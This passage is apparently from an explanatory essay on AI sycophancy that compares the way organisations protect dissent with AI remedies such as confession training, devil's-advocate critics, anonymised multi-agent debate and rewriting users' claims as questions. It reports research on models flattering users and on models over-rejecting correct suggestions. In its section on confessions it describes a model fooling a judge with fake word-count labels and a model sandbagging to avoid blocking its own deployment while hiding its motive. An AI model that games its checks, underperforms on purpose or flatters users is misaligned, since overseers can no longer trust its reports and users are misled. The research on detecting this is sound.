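| Expects a 40-cent slant when it is really 80 cents | $2.20 | $0.80 | $1.40 |

An unexpected increase in the slant weakens the convergence, as it did in the experiment. But users who take the advice at face value also move closer together, because the slanted suggestions still lie between the two original plans. So convergence alone doesn't prove that people were correcting for the slant.

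The case for correction is stronger when the advice consists of arguments. Someone who simply counted the arguments would take a 62% majority as support, but someone who expects an assistant to favour their side would find it unremarkable and might start to have doubts if it fell to 50%. Participants who used AI at least weekly also converged more, perhaps because they knew what to expect, although frequent users may also differ from others in many ways.

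### Why the results differ

| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Effect of agreement or agreeable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Changes in company strategy | Less flattered chief executives | Less change after poor results |
| Cheng and colleagues | Stated willingness to repair a conflict | Advice that the user was in the wrong | Less willingness |
| Batista and Griffiths | Discovery of a hidden rule | Random examples | Fewer discoveries and more confidence |
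| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Choices, mostly for money | No AI | Opposed choices moved closer together |

These studies seem to conflict largely because they make different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths's experiment suggests that an ordinary assistant can be worse than an unbiased source, while Conlon and Schwardmann's suggests that it can still be better than no advice. Both can be true because even slanted answers contain facts and objections that the user hadn't considered. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with outright disapproval, so their study shows that an assistant's verdict can influence people, but not whether they would be better off without it.

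Differences between the assistants probably explain less. Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so the chatbot that condemned them was the unusual one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them favoured the user's side, on average about as much as their ordinary chatbot did. None was as slanted as their more sycophantic version, and they found no upward trend in slant since 2024.

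People may not act as their answers suggest. Those who say they are unwilling to apologise may still do so later. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants judged AI advisers to be more convincing and more sycophantic than human ones, but their donations did not differ whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

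Agreement may do more harm when the question is about the user personally. The chief executives were judging their own ability, and the people in quarrels were judging their own conduct. Deciding how to invest a few dollars has much less to do with self-image, and an assistant can add useful facts. This is a conjecture, because no study here varied only how personal the question was.

Chief executives may also be worse than AI users at discounting praise. Many users have probably noticed that chatbots tend to agree, but executives hear praise from peers whose expertise they respect. According to Park and colleagues, these peers often disguise their praise, for example by presenting a compliment as a request for advice. Similar praise from several people can also seem independently confirmed, even when they all want the same favour.

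The participants in the three experiments on sycophantic advice were members of the public recruited online, not managers deciding for a company. Leaders might react differently, since people who feel powerful tend to take less advice. Researchers could test this by having managers run a simulated struggling company with no assistant, an ordinary one or a more agreeable one. If an assistant's agreement has the same effect as a peer's flattery, managers with the ordinary assistant should keep a failing strategy longer than those with none. If managers instead discount the assistant's bias toward agreement and use the facts it provides, they should abandon the strategy sooner than those with none.

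## Can dissent be protected or assigned?

Organisations have long used two remedies for too much agreement. They promise not to punish people who object or admit a mistake, or they appoint someone to object. A company can use either remedy in an AI system, but an assistant has no job to lose and may have no opinion of its own to hold back. If either works, it may work for different reasons than it does with people.

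### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the safety rules for American aviation and, as Eisenbraun explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, can punish people who break them. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace therefore has a good reason not to tell the FAA. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the investigation of a 1974 airline crash showed that people in the industry weren't sharing information.

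The FAA responded by having the space agency NASA collect the reports. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have been able to send them to NASA since April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA as a third party. NASA has no power over a pilot's licence, so in Emerson's terms the pilot doesn't depend on it. The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a website for pilots.

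The FAA can waive the penalty for someone who filed a report in time, but it can still find that the person broke the rules, according to *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a summary by the law firm Shackelford. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations that involved no crime or accident.

Pilots often file a report to get the waiver, according to AOPA. The system therefore gives people who have broken a rule a reason to speak up, as well as making it safer. A pilot who notices a hazard without breaking a rule doesn't have that reason, so the reports probably cover some dangers better than others.

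### Diplomats who object to policy

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, to let diplomats send policy objections directly to senior officials. The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* reports that the secretary of state must read and answer each message within 90 days. An older edition of the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* makes the heads of overseas missions responsible for sending messages on promptly and protecting their authors from "any penalty, reprisal, or recrimination".

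Few diplomats use the channel. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* cites an internal count of more than 200 messages between 1971 and 1995, or about eight a year.

People disagree about whether dissent messages achieve anything. The Foreign Service Journal (2023), published by the diplomats' professional association, maintains that they do, for instance by prompting a policy review or changing a timetable. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of dissent channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, is more pessimistic. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation. Some said they had faced reprisals, although others who had used a channel said they had not. The group found few public cases in which a message changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. But the State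 Department treats the messages and their senders' names as highly sensitive, so successes might seldom become public.

Diplomats have weaker protection than pilots. A pilot reports to an outside body and can gain a definite benefit from reporting. A diplomat criticises a decision that superiors have made or must carry out, and then relies partly on superiors to prevent reprisals. Retaliation is also hard to prove when it takes the form of a missed promotion, which could have other explanations.

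### Why more reports can mean fewer errors

Protection should increase the number of reports, which makes that number hard to interpret. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected that hospital units with better leadership would make fewer errors in giving drugs. Across eight units, the detected error rate was instead higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Edmondson's explanation is that the count depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the errors they make:

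detected errors = actual errors × share detected

Suppose a well-run hospital unit makes 20 errors and its staff report 80% of them, while a badly run unit makes 30 and its staff report 30%. The well-run unit records 16 errors and the badly run one records 9, so a hospital that ranked units by recorded errors would reward the manager of the badly run unit.

Harvard Magazine reports that a nurse in a punitive unit felt scolded like a naughty toddler after making a mistake. In more open units, managers talked with their staff about mistakes they had made themselves. Eight units are a small sample, though, and the well-rated ones could actually have made more errors.

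Other research confirms that many problems go unreported. *Barriers to reporting clinical errors in operating theatres and intensive care units* cites a study in Tehran in which nurses made an average of 19.5 errors each over three months, and only a third of those errors were reported. People also fail to report for reasons other than fear. In *Real-Time Reporting of Small Operational Failures in Nursing Care*, nurses recorded operational failures at about half the rate that outside observers had found in earlier work. Most of these were small problems such as faulty equipment, and the effort of recording them during a shift may have put nurses off.

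A developer who compares two AI agents by how many failures they disclose faces the same problem. The agent with fewer disclosures may be more reliable, or it may just be less candid. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each agent's report against the record of its actions.

### Protecting a model's admissions

Nobody can demote a model, and the closest thing to punishment is a training signal that makes an answer less likely in future. A developer who wants to protect a model's admissions therefore has to change how training scores them.

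OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to protect a model's admissions of fault. The model first answers the user, and training rewards the answer for the usual qualities, including correctness, style and helpfulness. A system message then asks for a "confession", a separate report on that answer. The report lists the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated is not penalized for admitting it.

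In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds. They imagine a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. They also suppose that a false confession would fool its judge half the time. To complete the example, suppose that the judge accepts an honest confession 80% of the time and that each success earns one point.

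| What the model does | Answer | Confession | Total | Total if admitting a trick cancelled the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt and reports it honestly | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Uses the trick and admits it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Uses the trick and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, a model that used a trick gets more reward by admitting it than by denying it. If admitting it cancelled the answer's reward, the model would do better to deny it. But separate rewards also mean that the model is still rewarded for the trick, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The FAA avoids rewarding deliberate violations by excluding them from its waiver. OpenAI's method protects deliberate misconduct too, which Barak and colleagues expect to be the easiest kind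 for a model to demonstrate.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model failed to comply and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all answers, so the share of bad answers that the model didn't confess to depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if half the answers were bad and 44% if a tenth were.

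In another experiment, a judge that was poor at counting scored a model on writing sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Although the same judge scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate during training and eventually disclosed nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues think this happened because an admission is easier to produce and to check than a convincing lie.

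Most of the failures the method missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. Results on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) appeared to get worse after training. In most of the misses on that test, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out problems nobody thought to raise.

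These weaknesses matter for sycophancy because a model that gives a user's claim too much weight, as the evidence account holds, may give an answer that matches its own assessment and so have nothing to confess. Neither OpenAI post reports a direct test of undeserved agreement. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether a monitor could detect that a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many of those tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering.

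Confession training could also affect ordinary answers, because it adjusts the same weights that produce them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into a small set of extra weights, which the developer switches off while the model answers the user.

### Written permission to disagree

Developers also publish rules that allow their models to disagree. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told the assistant not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. The October 2026 revision puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values, which also include honesty and transparency. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to give honest opinions even when they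 are unwelcome and to point out when a plan seems mistaken, while respecting the person's decision. Anthropic also allows Claude to disagree with the company itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want an assistant that serves people without deferring to them about facts. An instruction can determine what the assistant should do, such as write a speech in favour of fasting, but not whether fasting works. OpenAI starts from what the user is trying to achieve, which could justify correcting a false belief that would defeat the user's purpose. Anthropic says more directly that the assistant may disagree.

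Written permission to disagree with users is a poor guide to whether a model will do so. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Anthropic presumably wants Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 to follow the same principles, yet Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions almost four times as often as Opus 5 in the test by Shapira and colleagues.

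### Appointed critics and sincere ones

A leader can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan instead of waiting for someone to disagree. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. They add that the benefits of disagreement fade quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

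Assigning a devil's advocate can also improve managers' decisions. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied middle managers working on strategy in a laboratory. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less willing to accept those decisions.

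Much of this evidence leaves out unequal power. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. However, most participants were students, and the experiments did not involve leadership. This is a serious gap because having a boss may stop people from objecting. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that groups with a directive leader were more inclined to seek information that supported their preferred option. An appointed critic reduced this bias, but genuine disagreement reduced it more.

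The psychologist Charlan Nemeth wanted to know whether an appointed critic could match a sincere one. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth describes two experiments. In the first, participants used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. Each participant seemed to be in a group of four, but the other three members' messages were scripted. Two members agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

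The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments for high compensation. People who faced the sincere dissenter thought of points on both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when they believe the argument. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections each time. Depending on the version, the advocate's real opinion was unknown, opposed to the script, or the same as it. A dissenter whom nobody had asked to object led the group to produce more or better solutions, but none of the advocates did.

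There is a sensible reason to discount an appointed critic. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a plan is flawed, and has a colleague who objects to 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. If the colleague objects, the chance that the plan is flawed rises to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

An appointed critic objects to every plan, so the objection alone leaves the estimate at 30%, and only the critic's arguments can change it. But this can't explain the whole result, because in one version everybody knew that the advocate believed the scripted position, and having an advocate still didn't help. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

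### AI as the devil's advocate

An assistant that criticises a plan because the user asked for criticism resembles the appointed critic, and the user learns little from the mere fact that it objects. But it may argue better than a reluctant colleague. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites evidence that human advocates often make superficial arguments for positions they don't hold. A language model can argue fluently for almost any position, and it has no working relationship to protect.

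In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an AI critic in groups with unequal power. They divided 48 Korean participants into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", who chatted online about whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. They also told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior got extra pay. Each group held one discussion without AI and one in which GPT-4o raised a gentle counterargument about every eight messages.

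| Average rating, out of 7 | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |

The AI critic made both juniors and seniors more satisfied, but the changes in how safe they felt weren't statistically significant. Juniors with the AI critic still felt much less safe than seniors without it, and the seniors still had the same power over the junior's pay.

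A larger paper by the same team, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), reports on 96 participants in 24 groups. It too found that juniors were more satisfied with the AI critic but felt no safer. However, both papers report the same average safety score for these juniors (4.08) and the same standard deviation (2.15), so the later paper probably includes the earlier groups and, if so, doesn't independently confirm the finding. In its other twelve groups, the critic could also present the junior's private objections as its own, and juniors felt less safe than without AI.

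The critic did little to change whose preference prevailed. Across the conditions, the group's decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and juniors with the AI critic didn't feel significantly more influential. Some seniors admitted they ignored the AI because it wasn't a person. A company could therefore use such a critic to make junior staff happier with decisions they still can't affect. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiments can't show whether the critic improved the decisions.

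Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a task with a correct answer. In each of 138 groups, three people of equal rank had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information favored a different candidate, so a group could be sure of the right choice only by pooling what its members knew. Without AI, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate. With AI help, 56.5% did, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

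The AI in this study didn't know which candidate was best. Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and it intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It gave devil's advocacy a higher score when people were agreeing quickly without considering alternatives. Nearly all participants received a summary and most also heard from the devil's advocate, so the study can't show how much the criticism contributed. Most of the effect might have come from the summaries helping people keep track of what each member knew.

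None of these studies tested groups with unequal power on a question with a correct answer. A new experiment could give one member of Córdova and colleagues' groups control over the others' bonuses, then compare summaries alone with criticism alone. This would show whether an AI critic helps a group find the truth when one person is the boss.

A user working alone can also ask an assistant to argue against a plan. To test whether the criticism is informative, the user could make the same request about a sound plan and a flawed one. If the assistant reports equally serious problems with both, it is only doing what the user asked.

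### Models that reject too much

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proposed penalising a model for agreeing with users' false beliefs. A developer who can't tell which beliefs are false might penalise all agreement instead, and the model may then reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

Suppose a model accepts 95% of users' true claims and 64% of their false ones. With the same strength of training as in the earlier example (β = 0.5), a penalty of 0.5 on all agreement divides the odds of acceptance by about 2.72 for both true and false claims.

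| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Errors per 1,000 claims, if 80% are true | Errors per 1,000 claims, if 50% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 95% | 64% | 168 | 345 |
| After the penalty | 87% | 40% | 179 | 260 |

The penalty prevents many errors when half the claims are true, but when 80% are true, it causes slightly more errors than it prevents because the model rejects so many correct claims. In this example, a blanket penalty helps only if more than about 24% of users' claims are false. A sycophancy test that used only false claims would show a large improvement in both cases.

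Real models seem both to reject right suggestions and to accept wrong ones. In the test of the two Claude models, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. If exactly half of those suggestions were right, Opus 5 accepted at most 42% of the right ones, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56% of the wrong ones. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of resistance to false claims, but a user correcting a real mistake might prefer Sonnet 5.

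Attempts to reduce deference have often made models less open to correction. This happened when Vijjini and colleagues warned GPT-5 against authority bias and when Shapira and colleagues zeroed weights in two small models. Developers can test for this problem by giving models true claims as well as false ones, and checking whether a good argument still changes a model's answer more often than a bare assertion.

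## Do anonymity and hidden opinions produce more candid advice?

An organisation can also encourage candour by hiding who is speaking or what the boss thinks. With an anonymous suggestion box, the boss doesn't know whom to punish. If the boss speaks last in a meeting, nobody knows which view to agree with. Anonymity has little use for an assistant that answers a single user, but hiding the user's opinion is still useful.

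### Anonymous criticism

In the 1980s, developers built meeting software that let people type comments anonymously, hoping to reduce the pressure to conform. *Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) pooled 12 studies of such software, covering 1,432 people in 332 groups. Anonymous groups made many more critical remarks than named groups (a correlation of 0.51), but their decisions were no better (a correlation of −0.02). Roughly three-quarters of anonymous groups would be more critical than the typical group, compared with a quarter of named groups, while 49% of anonymous groups and 51% of named groups would make above-average decisions.

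In one of the pooled studies, by Jessup and Tansik (1991), anonymity made members more critical when they sat close together but less critical when they were too far apart to see each other.

*Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000) suggests one reason the extra criticism might not help. In this laboratory study, anonymity took away some of the ways people persuade each other and made discussions harder to coordinate. Members found ways to label each other. Readers of unsigned criticism also can't tell whether its author knows the subject.

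These results may not apply to staff who fear their boss. Most of the groups that Postmes and Lea reviewed came together only for the experiment and met for no more than 30 or 40 minutes, so members had little reason to fear each other.

Anonymity can also make managers less likely to act on feedback. According to *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations*, when staff volunteered negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if it was anonymous. Requiring staff to give feedback reduced this difference. Perhaps managers suspect that a few disgruntled people wrote the voluntary comments, but find it harder to dismiss comments from the whole team.

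Anonymity may also remove a reason to be careful. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle had 150 people rate videos of four trainers. Raters who were held accountable for their accuracy were better than anonymous raters at telling which trainers were better overall, although this was only one of four measures of accuracy.

### Objections delivered by an AI

An assistant that talks to one user has little to gain from anonymity. It has no career to protect, and it has no reputation with that user unless the product stores notes. The user also knows that the answer came from the assistant.

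Anonymity could still help employees who use an AI system to raise objections. An employee could describe a problem to the AI, which would reword it and pass it to the boss. This would hide the employee's writing style as well as their name.

The content of an objection can still reveal its author. Suppose a boss with a staff of ten receives an unsigned objection about a supplier. One employee deals with that supplier and is 20 times as likely to have raised it as each of the other nine. The chance that this employee wrote it is

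20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 0.69

In the experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, juniors felt less safe when an AI critic could pass on their private objections. This may be because each group had only one junior, so the seniors could easily have guessed the source.

An intermediary would probably protect people better in a large company, where it could wait to report a problem until several employees had raised it. Employees would also have to trust whoever runs the intermediary. NASA has no power over the pilots who send it reports, whereas an employer that runs its own AI system might be able to read the logs. The intermediary adds a step at which bad news can get lost, so the company should check that it doesn't soften objections.

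### Models that debate without names

Developers sometimes have several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested whether it matters that the models know whose answer is whose. In the ordinary version, each of five copies of a model saw its own previous answer and one other copy's answer, with labels showing which was which. In the anonymous version, the two answers appeared in random order without labels.

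The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed. Since the copies were identical, neither answer was more likely to be right on average, so a model that ignored the labels should have kept its own answer about as often as it switched. The table shows the results for medical questions.

| Model | Switched, with labels | Kept its answer, with labels | Switched, without labels | Kept its answer, without labels |
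|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |

Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels made models favour the other copy's answer in 18 of 20 cases.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a formula that separates a model's belief in each answer from the weight it gives to the source:

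chance of switching = (belief in the other answer + weight of the other source) / total

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's belief is 6 for its own answer and 2 for the other. If it adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 6 to the other copy's, the total is 15 and it switches with a probability of 8/15, or 53%. If it adds 3.5 to each, the probability is 5.5/15, or 37%. With the labels, the model therefore gives up its answer more often than not, even though it believed that answer three times as strongly as the other.

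Anonymity reduced harmful changes more than useful ones. For Qwen 2.5 32B on the medical questions, right answers changed to wrong ones 64.3% less often, and wrong answers changed to right ones 14.9% less often. But the groups' final accuracy hardly changed. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected because removing labels gives the models no new evidence. Anonymous groups of people likewise became more critical without making better decisions.

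Unequal power can't explain the deference in this experiment, because the copies all had the same rank. They may instead have treated another agent's answer as a correction.

Removing names may do little if a model can still identify its own answer. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system in which three AI evaluators score political statements from −2 to +2, receive each other's scores and can revise their own. Replacing the models' names with a placeholder in that exchange changed the average movement of their scores towards each other by less than 0.02 points. With GPT-5.2 in all three roles, the movement was 0.644 points with names and 0.641 without.

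The evaluators could still see the name of the model that had checked the facts. Dietrich then hid that name too and found that visible names had increased deference in groups of identical models but reduced it in a mixed group. A developer who hid names in only one place could wrongly conclude that names had no effect.

Models can also recognise each other from past interactions. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), AI agents sometimes kept favouring their own group after the researchers hid the group labels, because the agents remembered each other's groups by name. When the researchers also gave the candidates random new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models.

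A developer could instead have each model commit to an answer before it sees the other models' answers, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recommends. The experiments in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) give a good reason to do so, because wrong answers from peers misled initially correct models more effectively than right answers corrected initially wrong ones.

### When the adviser doesn't know the boss's opinion

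People also seem to think more independently when they don't know what others want to hear. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on people who had to answer to someone for a decision. They shifted towards that person's view if they knew it, and thought in a more careful and complex way if they didn't.

This only indirectly supports the common advice that leaders should speak last. Staff who have worked with a leader for years may be able to guess the leader's view and conform to that guess.

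Another person's opinion can influence a judgment even when the judge outranks them. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played supervisors who rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work. They judged poor work more leniently if they had seen the subordinate's own rating of it or expected to give the subordinate feedback. *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), with 261 students, also found that self-ratings affected the students' judgments of poor work but not of good work. Hiding an opinion can therefore be useful even when the adviser has nothing to fear from the person who holds it.

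A developer can hide a user's opinion from an assistant without knowing why the assistant tends to agree with users. An assistant that never receives the opinion can't overrate it as evidence, defer to it out of habit or try to please the person who holds it. If two users with opposite views send exactly the same question and nothing else, any difference between the answers is due to chance. An opinion is also easier to hide from an assistant than from an experienced employee, because an assistant in a new conversation without stored notes has little to guess from.

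However, hiding the user's opinions won't prevent every kind of sycophancy, because a model that praises almost every plan will also praise one whose author it knows nothing about.

### Asking instead of asserting

The simplest way for users to hide an opinion is to ask a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) used 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers rewrote each question as statements, beliefs and convictions on both sides, making 440 prompts in all. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them, and two models scored the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

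Dubois and colleagues found almost no sycophancy in response to questions. The other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher, and sycophancy increased with the user's certainty.

The researchers then tested ways to reduce sycophancy when the user does state a view. Their statistical model gives each method a coefficient, and the difference between two coefficients shows how the odds of a higher sycophancy score change. For the best method, the odds fell to about a fifth of what they were with no remedy:

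exp(−0.55 − 1.13) ≈ 0.19

| What happened to the user's statement | Coefficient | Odds of a higher score, relative to no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| The model was told not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| A separate model rewrote it and passed on the question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

In the third method, the user's statement was still in the conversation when the model answered. In the fourth, the answering model received only the question, and sycophancy fell much further. Comparing the two is the closest the experiment comes to testing the effect of hiding the user's opinion.

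Hiding who held the opinion helped much less. When models changed "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by only about a fifth. An instruction not to be sycophantic halved them. Wang and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from "they believe", perhaps because "they" could be anyone, while "the user" is plainly the person asking.

The scoring may exaggerate the benefit of questions because it counts excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement, and there is no stated opinion in a plain question to agree with. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advice improved. Dubois and colleagues say future work should check whether answers stay accurate after rewriting and whether the benefit lasts in longer conversations.

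A neutral question also won't hide an opinion already stored in the assistant's memory. Turning off memory should help, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw more agreement when a prompt included the user's profile, but they didn't test a commercial product's memory setting.

### One business plan, three requests

Suppose a bakery owner has written a plan for a second shop, with monthly costs of $12,000 and earnings of $3 per customer after ingredients. The shop would need 4,000 customers a month, or about 133 a day, to break even. The owner forecasts 150 a day but mentions in the plan that the first shop gets only 120.

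The owner could send the plan to their usual assistant, say that they have worked on it for a year and are convinced it will succeed, and ask for an opinion. The experiments suggest that the personal framing, the owner's confidence, and any notes the assistant has about the owner's hopes from earlier conversations all make agreement more likely. The assistant might praise the owner's preparation and accept the forecast without asking why the new shop should be busier than the old one.

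The user could ask more neutrally whether the shop is likely to make a profit in its first year, and why. This is better than asking what is wrong with the plan, because an assistant asked for faults will probably find them even in a sound plan. But the plan may open with an enthusiastic summary that reveals the user's opinion, and the assistant's notes may still reveal whose plan it is.

The owner could also remove the summary and send the plan, with the same neutral question, to a separate reviewer, such as another model or the same one in a new conversation with memory turned off. It would be best to read the review directly, because the usual assistant might soften the criticism if asked to summarise it.

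| | Personal request | Neutral request | Separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's opinion | Stated | Perhaps visible in the plan or stored notes | Hidden |
| Whose plan it is | Stated | Easy to guess | Hidden |
| Facts missing from the plan | Available if the owner has mentioned them | Available only from stored notes | Available only if the owner adds them |

The last row shows the main drawback of hiding context. Suppose the owner told the usual assistant that the landlord had agreed to cut the rent by $2,000 a month, but never added this to the plan. If the new shop attracts 120 customers a day, like the first one, it will earn $10,800 a month before fixed costs. The reviewer would predict a monthly loss of $1,200, but with the lower rent the shop would make an $800 profit.

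The owner should therefore hide their conviction but include the landlord's offer. Opinions and facts aren't always easy to separate, though. If the owner is confident because they have worked on that street for ten years, their confidence is also evidence about the forecast.

Losing that evidence may matter less than it seems. In the earlier example based on Prendergast's theory, the worker who heard no hint was off by 1, while the worker who conformed was off by 4. The owner can also weigh the review against their own opinion afterwards, although people who feel powerful tend to take too little advice. A missing fact does more damage, because an owner who receives only a verdict may not realise that the reviewer would have changed it had they known the fact.

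Anonymity could also hide useful information about expertise. Choi and colleagues gave some models the role of a doctor and others the role of a general assistant, and found that anonymity reduced deference to both by a third. Little useful information was lost, because models in both roles were right about 80% of the time on medical questions, but a real doctor and a trainee could differ much more in accuracy.

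Automatic rewriting has a similar risk, and Dubois and colleagues warn that it could subtly change what a user means. For example, a user might write that they want to stop taking a medicine because it makes them dizzy. If a program turned this into a general question about whether people should stop taking the medicine, it would leave out the dizziness as well as the user's opinion.

The bakery's owner could keep most of the benefit by revealing information in stages. The reviewer would first assess the plan without knowing the owner's opinion. The owner would then mention the landlord's offer, and finally say how convinced they are. The offer should change the assessment. If the owner's conviction also changes it, the reviewer should be able to name something the owner knows that justifies the change.
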